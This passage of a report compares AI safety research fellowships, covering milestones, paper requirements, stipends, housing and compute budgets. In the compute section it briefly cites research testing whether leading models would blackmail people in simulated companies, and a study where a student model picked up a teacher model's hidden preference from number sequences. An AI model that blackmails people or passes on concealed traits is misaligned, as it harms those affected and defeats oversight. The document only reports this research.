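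Rocket and colleagues take the median of 76 as a sign that most fellows can formulate and present a research plan effectively. But without comparison grades for plans by experienced researchers, it's hard to know how good a 76 is. Fellows also had a workshop, office hours and help from research managers, so the scores partly reflect this support.

The plan's usefulness in grant applications is better evidence in its favor. MATS based it on the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, a funder that supports many people in AI safety, and many fellows reused parts of their plans when they applied for money to continue. At the start of the program, 69% of fellows felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal. By the end, 82% felt confident or very confident. The fund supported 30 of the 42 fellows who applied for the extension. One of its grantmakers had also run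 a workshop on how the fund makes decisions, so these results can't be attributed to the plan alone.

If a plan takes 15 hours, the 30 fellows in the example program spend 450 hours in total, about 3% of their working time. They save some of that time later by reusing their plans in funding applications.

A research plan has higher stakes when it also helps decide who gets an extension. MATS chose fellows for its extension based on their mentors' endorsements, their plan grades and whether they had secured outside funding, so the plan could affect two of the three criteria. Rocket and colleagues write elsewhere in the same retrospective that the grades informed these decisions only "occasionally", so it is unclear how much a poor grade hurt. One mentor complained that a research manager couldn't answer a fellow's questions about the extension application. Fellows should know before they start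 writing who will see the grade and how much it counts.

### Talks, posters and demo days

The winter cohort ended with ten-minute talks at a symposium. Audience members could award up to 50 points for what the fellow had done, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. Fellows prepared with weekly lightning talks and an evening of "PowerPoint Karaoke", where they presented someone else's slides.

The median talk scored 86, ten points higher than the median plan, but the two scores aren't comparable. MATS paid alumni to grade the plans, while anyone at the symposium could grade a talk, including the speaker's friends. The average talk received 15 evaluations, and one received only four. If one person gives a talk 50 and everyone else gives it 90, its average is 80 with four evaluations and about 87 with fifteen. The scores are useful as feedback, but an organizer shouldn't use small differences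 between them to decide who gets funding.

By January 2026, the final milestone was a poster (MATS, 2026). MATS doesn't explain the change there, but larger cohorts had made it impractical for everyone to give a talk. A guest who spends ten minutes at each poster can see 18 in a three-hour session, so with 120 fellows, each guest will miss most of the posters. But the guests who stop can ask detailed questions, which is probably more useful to a fellow looking for a job or a collaborator than polite attention from a full room.

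SPAR holds a virtual Demo Day with posters and lightning talks, and in one year awarded $7,000 in prizes. People from organizations such as METR, Constellation and Redwood attend. Remote fellows can't meet potential employers by chance in an office, so a scheduled event matters more to them. Prizes may encourage fellows to prepare well, but they favor projects that are easy to explain in a few minutes.

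### Blind review for the extension

MATS now bases extension decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones. The blinding should reduce the influence of a famous mentor or an impressive previous employer on the result.

The milestones probably matter more under this rule than before. According to an earlier version of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MATS required fellows to secure outside funding for the extension, and Rocket and colleagues valued that funding as an external evaluation of the research. MATS now arranges the money itself, so blind reviewers may be the main check on a mentor's opinion.

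Blinding has limits in a small field, where a reviewer who knows the subject may recognize a project from its topic or code. Posters are especially hard to blind because the fellow normally stands beside the poster to answer questions. To review them blind, an organizer would need to collect the poster files and have people who missed the session judge them. The mentor's endorsement can't be blind, since the mentor knows whose work it is.

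Reviewers who don't know the fellow also can't tell that someone was ill for two weeks, or that a strong result depended on code the mentor had already written. A short factual note from the research manager could supply this context without naming anyone. But the manager would then be part of the evaluation, and fellows may be less open with them.

### PIBBSS's three reports

In 2023, PIBBSS asked fellows for project reports at the start, middle and end of the fellowship. According to Nora and Dusan (2024), each report covered the research goal, the plan, the theory of change, progress so far and a pre-mortem, in which the fellow imagines that the project has failed and explains why.

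A pre-mortem asks fellows to name their project's weaknesses, which makes those weaknesses easier to admit. If a fellow writes in June that the necessary data may not exist, the organizers can ask about the data in July. The first report also comes early enough for the fellow to change the research question. Nora and Dusan say the reports provided structure and accountability and don't mention grades, so fellows may have had less reason to hide problems than they would in a graded plan.

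Nora and Dusan believe the reports increased both the amount and the quality of research output that outsiders can read and judge. This is plausible, but other changes PIBBSS made that year may also have contributed. Fellows had about three more years of research experience on average than the 2022 cohort, they spent six weeks together in Prague, and the organizers paid more attention to output in general. Even with three reports, one of the 18 fellows is listed as having submitted no written work.

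PIBBSS kept structured reporting in 2024 and saw more publication-ready work. It says the research was more complete because the fellows were more senior, so that year's results don't show how much the reports helped.

The main requirements of these programs and two others compare as follows:

| Program | During the program | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Research plan, usually halfway | Poster at a symposium |
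| PIBBSS, 2023 | Reports at the start and middle | Final report and symposium talk |
| SPAR | Midterm report | Final report and Demo Day presentation |
| LASR Labs | Project preferences after the first week | Submitted paper |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | None announced | Substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |

### What a compulsory paper does to a project

LASR Labs, which describes its program as "built for research output", lets teams submit their required paper as a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper (Riggs and Robertson, 2025, *LASR Labs*). A preprint doesn't need a reviewer's approval, so every team can finish on time even if its results are modest. OpenAI also accepts benchmarks and datasets, which can be useful even if the fellow's original hypothesis was wrong.

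Requiring a paper encourages fellows to choose safe questions. Suppose a fellow can choose between a project with an 80% chance of producing a modest paper and one with a 20% chance of a result ten times as valuable. If a modest paper is worth 1 and a failed project is worth nothing, the risky project has an expected value of 2, compared with 0.8 for the safe one. But a fellow who must produce a paper is better off choosing the safe one, because the risky project fails four times out of five. A program that aims for ambitious research has to let some fellows finish with a clear account of why an idea didn't work.

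Some good projects also fit poorly into a standard machine-learning paper. One PIBBSS fellow in 2023 developed a proposal for using liability law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Another looked for a decision-making algorithm with a particular set of properties and found one that had many of them but lacked some important ones. A 2024 fellow spent the program learning about AI safety in order to write journalism about it. If PIBBSS had required conference papers, these fellows would have had to choose different projects or not join the program.

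Programs still have good reasons to require a paper. Writing one forces fellows to state exactly what they found, compare it with earlier work and check claims that seemed obvious in conversation. The finished paper is also something people outside the program can read and a credential employers can see. At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, more than 60% of fellows considered their publication record an obstacle to a research career, making it the obstacle they named most often.

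Fellows can face pressure to publish even in programs that don't require a paper. MATS tells people who mainly want an academic credential or a line on their resume that they may want to reconsider applying. But mentors can set their own goals, and one MATS stream description, *Tomek Korbak, Micah Carroll*, says an ideal project ends with a submission to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. In the MATS megastream, projects usually lead to a first-author or co-first-author paper, but fellows often finish the work after the main program, with further funding and mentorship. Applicants should therefore ask both the mentor and the organizer what they would have to produce and by when.

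A reasonable compromise is to require a public write-up from everyone but leave its form open until about two-thirds of the way through, or week eight of twelve. By then, the mentor and fellow should know whether the results support a paper. If the results don't, the fellow can write a careful report of a negative result or release a dataset, and use the remaining time to check it.

### Fitting a conference deadline into twelve weeks

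ICLR set a deadline of 25 September 2026 for full papers, with abstracts due a week earlier. If the example program ran for 12 weeks from 6 July, papers would be due on its last day. Fellows who handed in a research plan at the end of week six, on 14 August, would have six weeks to finish their experiments and write the paper. If the program started on 28 September, it would begin three days after the deadline.

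Real cohorts vary just as much. The table also uses the 22 January 2027 deadline for full papers that ICML lists.

| Cohort | Dates | Deadline | When it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | 20 July–16 October | ICLR | Week 10 of 13 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September–5 February | ICML | Week 19 of 21 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 28 September–4 December | ICML | Seven weeks after the end |
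| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 11 January–9 April | ICML | Week 2 of 13 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 19 January–10 April | ICML | Week 1 of 12 |

The LASR Labs summer cohort could aim for ICLR, but after a week of choosing projects its teams had less than nine weeks before the deadline. They could use the three weeks left after the deadline to improve the paper or prepare another version. The MATS autumn fellows had seven weeks between the end of the main phase and the ICML deadline, which is useful mainly to those who kept working on their research instead of starting a new job. Fellows in the two winter cohorts would have to aim for another conference or a workshop.

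A paper can need more work after the fellowship ends. The LASR summer program ended on 16 October, but ICLR planned to release its reviews on 5 November and let authors respond until 18 November. A team that submitted to ICLR would have to answer reviewers, and perhaps run more experiments, about three weeks after its members went home. Teams should agree before they leave who will do this, and the organizer should make sure that person still has access to the code and computing resources.

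A rushed submission can also harm a newcomer's reputation. ICLR keeps all submissions public under their authors' names, including rejected and withdrawn ones. It asks first-time authors who aren't sure their paper is complete and correct to keep working and submit the following year. An organizer who requires submission to a particular conference may be pushing fellows to submit unfinished work against the conference's own advice.

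### Ending the program

A final presentation is a natural way to end the research, but it may not be enough to close the program for the cohort. In 2023, PIBBSS ended with a retreat and then a symposium that drew about 170 visitors. Nora and Dusan thought the symposium worked well as a capstone, and the published projects helped fellows with their next steps.

PIBBSS cut the retreat the following year but came to regret it, and hoped to hold one again when the budget allowed. A retreat lets fellows talk about what went wrong, decide which collaborations to continue and say goodbye, which is harder at a symposium, where they are busy presenting finished work to strangers.

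A program that can't afford a retreat could set aside one working day after the presentations. For the 30 fellows in the example program, this would take a total of 240 hours, or 1.7% of their time. The day should come after every deadline, including the one for extension applications, or fellows will spend it finishing their drafts.

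## Stipends, housing and other costs covered

Most full-time fellowships pay a stipend and cover some living costs, but they divide the money differently. MATS houses its fellows, while LASR Labs gives them a lump sum for living in London. Some programs advertise their pay by the week, others by the month or for the whole program.

The table below converts each program's pay to an amount per four weeks of full-time work. The GovAI figures come from After School Africa's *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)*. The figures for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which runs a summer fellowship in Massachusetts, come from *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. The table omits compute budgets, which fellows can't spend on themselves.

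| Program | Advertised pay | Pay for four weeks | Other living costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 a month | $5,000 | Housing, meals, travel |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $1,600 a week | $6,400 | Housing, travel, weekday lunch and dinner |
| Astra, from September 2026 | $8,400 a month | About $7,750 | Shared meals |
| Anthropic Fellows, in the US | $3,850 a week | $15,400 | None listed |
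| Anthropic Fellows, in Britain | £2,310 a week | £9,240 | None listed |
| CBAI, summer 2026 | $10,000 for 9 weeks | $4,444 | Housing for non-local fellows, weekday meals |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | £11,000 for 13 weeks | £3,385 | Food, travel |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | £15,000 for 13 weeks | £4,615 | Food, flights |
| ERA, winter 2027 | £10,000 for 10 weeks | £4,000 | Meals in working hours, travel |
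| GovAI, winter 2027 | £12,000 for 12 weeks | £4,000 | Weekday lunches, travel |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | £6,000 or £8,000 for 9 weeks | £2,667 or £3,556 | Travel, weekday meals, £2,000 toward housing for fellows from outside London |

Pay has risen quickly. LASR Labs increased its stipend by 36% from one cohort to the next, and MATS raised its weekly rate by 28%. Pivotal offered £5,000 for nine weeks in 2025, according to its *Applications Open*, and now pays at least £6,000.

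Many part-time programs pay nothing, which is easier to accept for someone who keeps their job. Paying everyone would also be expensive. If AI Safety Camp had paid the 159 participants in its ninth camp $40 an hour for about 100 hours each, the stipends would have cost $636,000. MATS pays its few part-time fellows in proportion to their hours, so someone who works 20 hours a week for 12 weeks gets $9,600.

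### Why the advertised sums mislead

MATS counts four weeks as a month. Its advertised stipend for winter 2027 is $6,400 a month, which equals $1,600 a week, or $40 an hour for 160 hours. Opportunity Desk (2026) lists a total of $12,500 for the 10-week autumn program, which is two and a half months at $5,000. An average calendar month is about 4.3 weeks. Astra runs for about five months, so its $8,400 is probably for a calendar month. If so, Astra pays about $1,350 more than MATS for four weeks of work, although the advertised monthly figures differ by $2,000.

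Housing costs can outweigh Astra's higher stipend. Constellation lists shared meals for Astra fellows but no housing, so an Astra fellow who pays more than about $340 a week in rent has less money left than a MATS fellow with free housing. Someone who already rents a room in Berkeley for less than that has more left at Astra.

Total stipends can also differ when weekly pay is the same. MATS offered $1,250 a week in both summer and autumn 2026, but the total was $15,000 in summer and $12,500 in autumn because the summer program was two weeks longer.

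Taxes make comparisons harder still. MATS warns fellows that they may owe tax on the stipend, depending on where they are resident. Salaried fellows, such as those at GovAI, would normally have tax deducted from their pay, while fellows on a stipend may have to set money aside for it. Before fellows accept an offer, organizers should tell them whether they will get a salary or a stipend, especially if they are moving between countries.

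### Housing, meals and travel as pay

ERA seems to have replaced free housing with cash. Opportunity Desk (2025) lists free accommodation and a salary equivalent to £34,125 a year (£656 a week) for ERA's eight-week winter 2026 program. For winter 2027, ERA offers £1,000 a week and doesn't list accommodation. If fellows now have to pay their own rent, they gain from the change only if they find a room in Cambridge for less than the extra £344 a week.

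Cash is more useful than provided housing to fellows who live nearby, must keep paying rent on a home elsewhere, or have a family with them and may have no use for a single room. But people from abroad can find it hard to rent a room for ten weeks, particularly if they have only just received a visa. An organizer who rents a whole building saves 30 people from searching separately.

Free housing and food also save fellows time. One former fellow told MATS it was "amazing" to focus on work for two months without thinking about food or logistics. A fellow who spent two working days looking for a room and five hours a week shopping and cooking would lose 76 hours over 12 weeks, though not all of that time would have gone to research.

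Giving housing money only to fellows who have to move is cheaper than giving it to everyone. CBAI reserves its free housing for non-local fellows, and Häberli and colleagues offer the £2,000 only to fellows from outside London. A standard Pivotal fellow who moves to London gets £8,000 in total, the same as a Senior Fellow who already lives there. If ten of the 30 fellows in the example program were local and housing cost $5,000 per person, the organizer would save $50,000 by housing only the other 20. But local fellows still have to pay rent during the program, so giving them a small payment may be fairer than giving them nothing.

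Meals are worth less than housing. At an assumed $15 each, weekday lunches and dinners over a 12-week program would be worth $1,800 (120 meals), or $150 a week. GovAI's weekday lunches would be worth half as much. Meals also bring the cohort together every weekday, which a larger stipend wouldn't do.

Travel costs vary more between fellows than other costs do. Suppose an organizer adds $800 to everyone's stipend instead of paying for flights. A fellow who lives nearby keeps nearly all of it, while one who flies from India may have to pay several hundred dollars more. Covering the actual fare avoids this, but only if the organizer books the flight or reimburses the fellow promptly. Fellows may also need to travel during the program, and Constellation gives those in Astra's strategy and governance stream $2,000 to attend workshops and conferences.

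### How MATS cut its stipend and later restored it

In summer 2023, fellows at MATS received $40 an hour from AI Safety Support, a separate organization that provided the stipends as grants. Many alumni then told MATS they would have come for less. The average respondent would have accepted $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have come for nothing. Among those who wanted some pay, the average minimum was $3,486 a month. (These figures don't quite fit together, since they imply an overall average of about $2,270, but the difference is too small to matter.)

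MATS and AI Safety Support set the next stipend at $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month. According to Rocket and colleagues, this rate would have satisfied 85% of the alumni and was still more than comparable academic programs paid. Constellation then adopted the same rate for its winter programs.

The share of people a stipend would satisfy is a much better guide than the average minimum they would accept. Suppose four people have minimums of $0, $0, $4,000 and $4,640 a month. The average is $2,160, but a program that paid that amount would lose half of them.

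MATS kept the $30 rate for at least two years. A listing with a September 2025 deadline, preserved by Longterm Wiki, gives $14,400 for 12 weeks. The stipend then rose slightly in 2026 and returned to $40 for winter 2027:

| MATS cohort | Weeks | Stipend for the main phase | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 8 | $12,800 | $40 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | $12,000 | $30 |
| Listing from September 2025 | 12 | $14,400 | $30 |
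| Summer 2026 | 12 | $15,000 | $31.25 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 | $12,500 | $31.25 |
| Winter 2027 | 12 | $19,200 | $40 |

The first row conflicts with a later MATS analysis of its alumni, which gives the summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour. That would mean there was no cut. The retrospective is more likely to be right because it lists the cut among the four main changes to the program and bases further calculations on it. The later analysis mentions the stipend only in passing and may have used the winter figure by mistake. MATS hasn't explained the difference.

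MATS also doesn't say why it restored the old rate. It may have had more money, or it may have lost applicants to programs that paid better. Prices have risen since 2023, so the same $40 now buys less.

### How many places a lower stipend buys

With a fixed budget, an organizer can estimate the number of places with a simple formula:

places = budget ÷ (stipend + other costs per fellow)

The other costs should include only those that rise with each extra fellow, such as housing, food and travel. They should exclude the director's salary, and office rent if there are empty desks.

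For a ten-week program, the cut from $40 to $30 an hour reduced each full-time stipend from $16,000 to $12,000. MATS had 63 fellows that winter. If stipends were the only cost, the $756,000 needed to pay them at the lower rate would have funded about 47 fellows at the old rate, so the cut would have added about 16 places. If each fellow also had an assumed $15,000 in other costs, the total budget of $1,701,000 would have funded about 55 fellows at the old rate, so the cut would have added about eight places.

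| Other costs per fellow | Fellows at $16,000 | Fellows at $12,000 | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 63 | 16 |
| $5,000 | 51 | 63 | 12 |
| $15,000 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| $30,000 | 58 | 63 | 5 |

MATS's estimate of about 18 extra places is higher than any of these. Even if there had been no other costs, saving enough for 18 fellows would have required a cohort of 72. Rocket and colleagues concede in a footnote that the budget wasn't really fixed, because a lower cost per fellow might encourage people to donate more. Extra donations could account for the difference, but the retrospective doesn't show how MATS arrived at 18. A similar cut may not fund as many places at other programs.

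A program can use the same formula to calculate how many places it would lose by raising its stipend. Suppose the example program pays each of its 30 fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks and spends another $15,000 on each. If it raises the stipend to $19,200 on the same budget, it can afford only 26 fellows. Whether the raise is worthwhile depends on how much better those 26 would be than the original 30, and on whether the program has enough mentors for 30. If a shortage of mentors, not money, limits the number of fellows, the program can pay more without cutting places.

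### What the alumni survey could not show

Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that their survey has survivorship bias. MATS could ask only people who had joined, so it never heard from anyone who stayed away because the stipend was too low. They add that this would be true at any stipend level.

The bias matters much less for estimating whom the cut would deter than for deciding whether $40 an hour was already too low. Someone who needed $50 would have stayed away at both $40 and $30, so leaving that person out doesn't distort the estimate. The cut would deter people who would come for $40 but not for $30, and the survey did include some of them, namely the 15% of alumni whom $4,800 a month wouldn't have satisfied.

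Hindsight is a more serious problem. By the time alumni answered, they knew whether MATS had helped their careers and no longer had to cover rent during the program. An applicant deciding whether to leave a job doesn't know how good the program will be or what will come after it. Some alumni said they gave low figures because they had savings, other funding, or a job to return to, or because housing and food were free. Someone without these would presumably need more.

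If the winter's applicants resembled the alumni, a 15% loss would have meant replacing nine or ten of the 63 fellows with the next people on the list. That looks like a good trade for 18 extra places, but the choice is much closer if there are only eight extra places. MATS had heard of one person who didn't apply because of the lower stipend, but most people who decide not to apply never tell the organizer.

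The stipend may also have affected what fellows could do afterward. At $30 an hour, each full-time fellow earned $4,000 less over the ten weeks than at the old rate. Funding became a greater obstacle to fellows' careers during that program, after becoming a smaller one the previous summer. Rocket and colleagues suggest this was because fewer mentors hired their fellows straight away. Lower savings may have contributed too, since a fellow with less money can't spend as long looking for the right job.

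### Who low pay keeps out

A low stipend favors people who have savings or few obligations. Suppose a software engineer earns $150,000 a year and must resign to join a 12-week program. The engineer gives up about $34,600 in salary and receives $14,400 at $30 an hour, or $19,200 at $40. Free housing helps only if the engineer can stop paying rent at home. A student with no other summer job gains income at either rate.

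Pivotal partly addresses this by paying Senior Fellows £2,000 more. If five people in a cohort of 25 are senior, this costs £10,000, compared with £50,000 to raise everyone's pay by the same amount. But seniority is a rough measure of need. A first-year student who supports a parent may need the money more than a professor on paid leave. ERA gives extra financial help in special cases to people making an impactful career transition. A small hardship fund like this can help people who wouldn't qualify for higher pay based on seniority, provided the organizer mentions it before people decide whether to apply.

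Pay also affects how seriously applicants take a program. One MATS alumnus who would have come for free still valued the stipend as a sign that "this is a serious programme that expects to get serious people". Experienced researchers may doubt that an unpaid program is worth three months, even if they don't need the money.

A very high stipend could attract people who care little about AI safety. This doesn't seem to have been a major problem at $30 an hour. In comments on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, MATS reported that mentors rated the median winter fellow 8 out of 10 for being motivated mainly by reducing AI risk. Asking mentors the same question about fellows paid $40 an hour would be an easy way to see whether this had changed.

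### Competition from Anthropic

Anthropic pays its fellows in the United States 2.4 times as much as MATS. Over 12 weeks the difference is $27,000, far more than a room and meals in Berkeley are probably worth. In Britain, Anthropic pays £2,310 a week, twice what LASR Labs pays and more than three times Pivotal's standard rate. The hypothetical engineer above would earn more as an Anthropic fellow than in their old job. Business Today reports that between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier Anthropic cohorts received job offers.

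Few nonprofits could match Anthropic's stipend without taking fewer fellows. If other costs are $15,000 per fellow, the example program needs $1,026,000 to fund 30 fellows at MATS's winter 2027 rate. The same budget would fund only 16 at Anthropic's rate.

Independent programs also compete with Anthropic for fewer applicants than the pay gap suggests. Many people are ineligible for Anthropic's program because of its work-permission rule. Most of its tracks are technical, though Business Today describes a newer one in economics and policy. People who want to study AI companies critically, or work on theory, may prefer an independent program even at half the pay.

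An applicant who chooses Anthropic over MATS usually still ends up working on AI safety, and MATS can give the place to someone else. The loss is greater when a project needs a rare skill that the next applicant doesn't have. Organizers can ask everyone who turns down an offer where they are going and whether a higher stipend would have changed their mind. If most of them declined because of the mentor or the research topic, raising the stipend won't change their decision.

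## Compute budgets and access to models

Fellows who experiment on AI models need computing power, or compute. They can rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run these models, by the hour. They can also pay a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI for each request they send to its model through an API, the interface that lets software use the model.

The kind of model access a fellow needs usually depends on the research question. To study a model's internal workings or train it further, a fellow normally needs an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the learned numbers (weights) that determine its behavior. Fellows at Anthropic developed a way to trace some of the steps a model takes towards an answer, then released it for others to use on supported models. Another group trained a "student" model on number sequences written by a "teacher" model with a preference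 for owls, and the student developed the same preference.

API access is enough when a fellow only needs to observe a model's behavior. For example, Anthropic's fellows tested whether 16 leading models would resort to harmful behavior such as blackmail in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information.

Coding agents are a third expense. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, Kane (2026) reports using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for all coding while taking part in MATS from January to March 2026. MATS paid for the $200-a-month subscription.

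### How large the budgets are

The table lists the compute budget that each program advertises per fellow, except for SPAR, which advertises a budget per project. The totals count four weeks as a month for MATS and use the advertised number of months for the other programs.

| Program | Advertised compute | Kind of figure | Total for the main phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $12,000 for 12 weeks | Stated budget | $12,000 |
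| MATS, autumn 2026 | $8,000 a month | Stated budget | $20,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, non-technical | Up to $8,000 a month | Ceiling | $24,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical | Up to $16,000 a month | Ceiling | $48,000 |
| Anthropic, first cohort in 2025 | About $10,000 a month, including other research costs | Average across a shared budget | About $60,000 |
| Anthropic, current version | About $15,000 a month | Approximate amount | About $60,000 |
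| Astra, empirical stream | About $15,000 a month | Approximate amount or ceiling | About $75,000 |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | Up to $30,000 | Grant that projects apply for | $30,000 |

MATS doubled its advertised weekly compute budget from $1,000 in summer 2026 to $2,000 in autumn, then raised it to as much as $4,000 for technical fellows in the winter 2027 cohort. The winter figures are ceilings, so actual spending may have grown much less than the advertised budgets. The application page for the winter cohort lists "$24k compute", which matches the ceiling for non-technical fellows.

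MATS doesn't explain the increases in its calls for applications. Kane reports that fellows in early 2026 had a budget of $1,000 a week, and that MATS would double this for the next cohort "to encourage more ambitious projects". But MATS had advertised $12,000 for the later cohort, or $1,000 a week. It may have raised the budget after advertising it.

Anthropic gave its first fellows about $10,000 a month each for six months and now offers about $15,000 a month for four, so the total per fellow is still about $60,000. The earlier budget, however, also had to cover human data (answers or judgments that researchers pay people to provide) and other research costs, which Anthropic listed separately for its 2026 cohorts.

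On Astra's main page, Constellation advertises about $15,000 a month for compute for each empirical fellow, but its call for applications says "up to" $15,000. It is safer for applicants to treat the figure as a ceiling until they have an offer with different terms. If these are calendar months, $15,000 is about $13,850 for four weeks, so MATS's new technical ceiling is higher than Astra's.

Programs differ in whether they offer policy fellows a compute budget. MATS offers them up to $8,000 of compute a month, while Constellation lists a travel budget but no compute budget for Astra's strategy and governance stream. Most policy reports require little more than a subscription to an AI assistant, which costs perhaps $600 for three months. A fellow who tests whether models can follow a proposed regulation, or uses them to classify thousands of documents, could spend far more.

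### What fellows actually spend

Before joining MATS, Kane assumed that a salary would be enough to pay for such experiments, but now thinks this is largely impossible for serious work. Kane and a teammate requested $3,000 on top of their normal budgets. A few fellows who worked on reinforcement learning each spent more than $40,000 in three months, over three times what MATS budgeted per fellow at the time.

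These figures come from one fellow and don't show what a typical project costs. Kane also thinks the pair could have been "a lot more stringent". A project can spend a lot because it needs to, or just because nobody had much reason to save money.

Published papers are a poor guide too, because they may report only the final experiments. Kane would like papers to state the cost of everything that led up to the main results. Organizers could ask fellows for this figure in their final reports and publish the range for each kind of project to help future organizers set budgets.

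### What $24,000 buys

Suppose a fellow in the example program has $24,000 for 12 weeks. GPU and API prices vary between providers and change often, so this example uses assumed prices: $3 an hour for one high-end GPU, $5 per million tokens that a model reads, and $25 per million tokens that it writes. A token is a word or part of a word. An organizer can replace these prices with current quotes:

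GPU cost = number of GPUs × hours × hourly price

API cost = number of runs × (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price)

In the table, a model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 in each short test, at a cost of $0.075. In each long agent run, it works through a task in many steps, reading 2 million tokens and writing 50,000, at a cost of $11.25.

| Use | Amount | Cost | Share of $24,000 |
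|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent subscription, at the price Kane gives | 3 months | $600 | 2.5% |
| Short tests of 16 models | 1,000 per model | $1,200 | 5% |
| Small training experiments | 100 batches of 16 GPU-hours | $4,800 | 20% |
| One longer training run | 8 GPUs for two weeks | $8,064 | 34% |
| Long agent runs | 1,000 | $11,250 | 47% |

All five together would cost $25,914, slightly more than the budget. A fellow could afford the short tests and the small training experiments, with plenty left for mistakes. Running 500 long tasks on each of 16 models would take 8,000 runs and cost $90,000, while testing two models on the same tasks would cost $11,250. The reinforcement learning projects that Kane describes would also exceed the budget, though MATS's $48,000 technical ceiling might cover some of them.

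A fellow can often get results sooner for the same cost by using more GPUs at once. Kane first ran experiments overnight, then realized that 32 GPUs could do in half an hour what two GPUs did in eight hours. Both use 16 GPU-hours, which cost $48 at the assumed price. The faster option allows several attempts in a day, as long as the experiment consists of runs that don't depend on each other.

The faster version has a small extra cost because Kane's software took two to six minutes to set up on each new GPU. If the provider charges for that time, setting up 32 GPUs adds about 1 to 3 GPU-hours, or 7–20% of the experiment's cost.

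A more expensive GPU provider can also be worth it if it saves fellows time. Kane first rented GPUs from RunPod but now recommends Modal, which costs about 1.5 times as much and handles most of the setup. At the assumed prices, Modal would add $24 to a 16-GPU-hour experiment. MATS's winter 2027 stipend is $40 an hour, so the time saved would cover the extra cost if Modal saved the fellow at least 36 minutes.

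More compute doesn't help much when fellows can't keep up with the results. Kane tried having four coding agents work on separate experiments at once, found serious logical flaws in all four experiments, and settled on two agents. An organizer who doubles the compute budget may also need to give fellows more help with experimental design.

### Equal shares, requests and shared pools

Equal shares are simple and let fellows plan from the first day, but they work poorly when project costs differ as much as they do here. Suppose 20 fellows in the example program need $6,000 each, eight need $24,000 and two need $40,000, for a total of $392,000. If the organizer divides that sum equally, each fellow gets about $13,000. The 20 fellows with cheap projects leave about $141,000 unspent, while the other ten run out of money. Covering the most expensive projects with equal shares would take $1.2 million.

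With a shared pool, the same $392,000 could cover everyone. Anthropic used a version of this in its pilot, where 10 to 15 fellows "collectively" had access to between $100,000 and $150,000 a month. One project could use far more than $10,000 in a month if others used less.

But a pool can favor whoever spends first. Kane's team spent about five of its 12 weeks exploring ideas with small experiments. A careful team like this could reach its main experiment after others had spent the money in an unsupervised pool. Strict monthly limits would also hurt such a team. If a fellow gets $8,000 a month and can't carry any of it over, money saved in the first month can't fund an expensive experiment in the third. Fellows should ask at the start whether unused money carries over, since MATS advertises monthly amounts without saying.

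The third option is to have fellows request money for specific costs. SPAR lets projects apply for up to $30,000 for expenses such as compute and API access. Giving the maximum to all of the more than 130 projects in its spring 2026 round would have cost over $3.9 million, so most projects presumably get much less or nothing. Funding by request suits a part-time program where many projects are cheap or don't involve experiments.

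BlueDot uses requests on a smaller scale for its technical project course. Most applications take less than 15 minutes, and participants can count on reimbursement only for costs BlueDot has confirmed in writing. Requests like these prevent waste, but a fellow who waits a week for approval loses a twelfth of a 12-week program. Requests can also disadvantage newcomers, because people with research experience know better what to ask for and may feel less awkward asking.

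MATS combines these methods. Fellows have individual budgets but can ask for more, as Kane did. MATS's job advertisement *Compute Administrator (Berkeley)* (2026) describes staff who top up fellows' accounts, set usage limits, track each fellow's spending and send budget alerts. They also review special requests from mentors and help fellows use MATS's own computing cluster.

At the advertised salary of $130,000 to $200,000 a year, an administrator for this supervision would cost about $30,000 to $46,000 for 12 weeks. That is 4–6% of the compute budget if each of the 30 fellows in the example program has $24,000 for compute. A smaller program could give the task to a research manager who already asks about compute at weekly check-ins.

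Some supervision is worth paying for. A fellow who leaves eight GPUs running from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday wastes $1,536 at the assumed price. An automatic alert would catch this on the first evening. Usage limits also reduce the damage if someone accidentally publishes an API key, the code that lets software charge requests to an account.

A new organizer could give every technical fellow a modest amount immediately, perhaps $5,000, and hold the rest in reserve. Fellows could then try several services before committing to one. Kane recommends requesting accounts with about $100 each in the first week. Staff could release larger sums once a fellow has a small working experiment and a cost estimate for the full version. They should answer these requests within a day or two and keep some of the reserve until the last month.

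### What fellows can and can't access

A large compute budget doesn't guarantee access to a lab's internal systems. OpenAI's fellows get API credits and other resources "as appropriate", but OpenAI says they won't have access to its internal systems. Anthropic originally required all fellows' projects to use public APIs and open models. For its 2026 cohorts, it said fellows would "primarily" use external infrastructure, which allows exceptions without guaranteeing them.

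Public models make research easier to publish and check. Other researchers can repeat the experiment without joining the company, and fellows can continue their work after the program if they find funding. The company also has less confidential information to protect when it reviews a paper. According to Anthropic, over 65% of its more than 200 fellows since early 2025 have published work from the fellowship. Public access probably contributes to that rate, as do Anthropic's selection of fellows and its emphasis on publication.

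Fellows without internal access can't test a model before its release, study how a company's training process produced a particular behavior, or examine a closed model's internals through an ordinary API. They can investigate the same questions on an open-weight model, but results from a smaller or differently trained model may not hold for the company's best one. Someone who mainly wants to study unreleased models would probably do better working at the company or a government testing institute.

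Independent programs can sometimes provide informal access. Kane found that being a MATS fellow created opportunities, and suggests using that status to ask for datasets, models or unpublished papers. A mentor who works at an AI company may also know which questions are worth asking, even when they can't share internal results. Fellows shouldn't build a project around informal access until they have written permission, including permission to publish.

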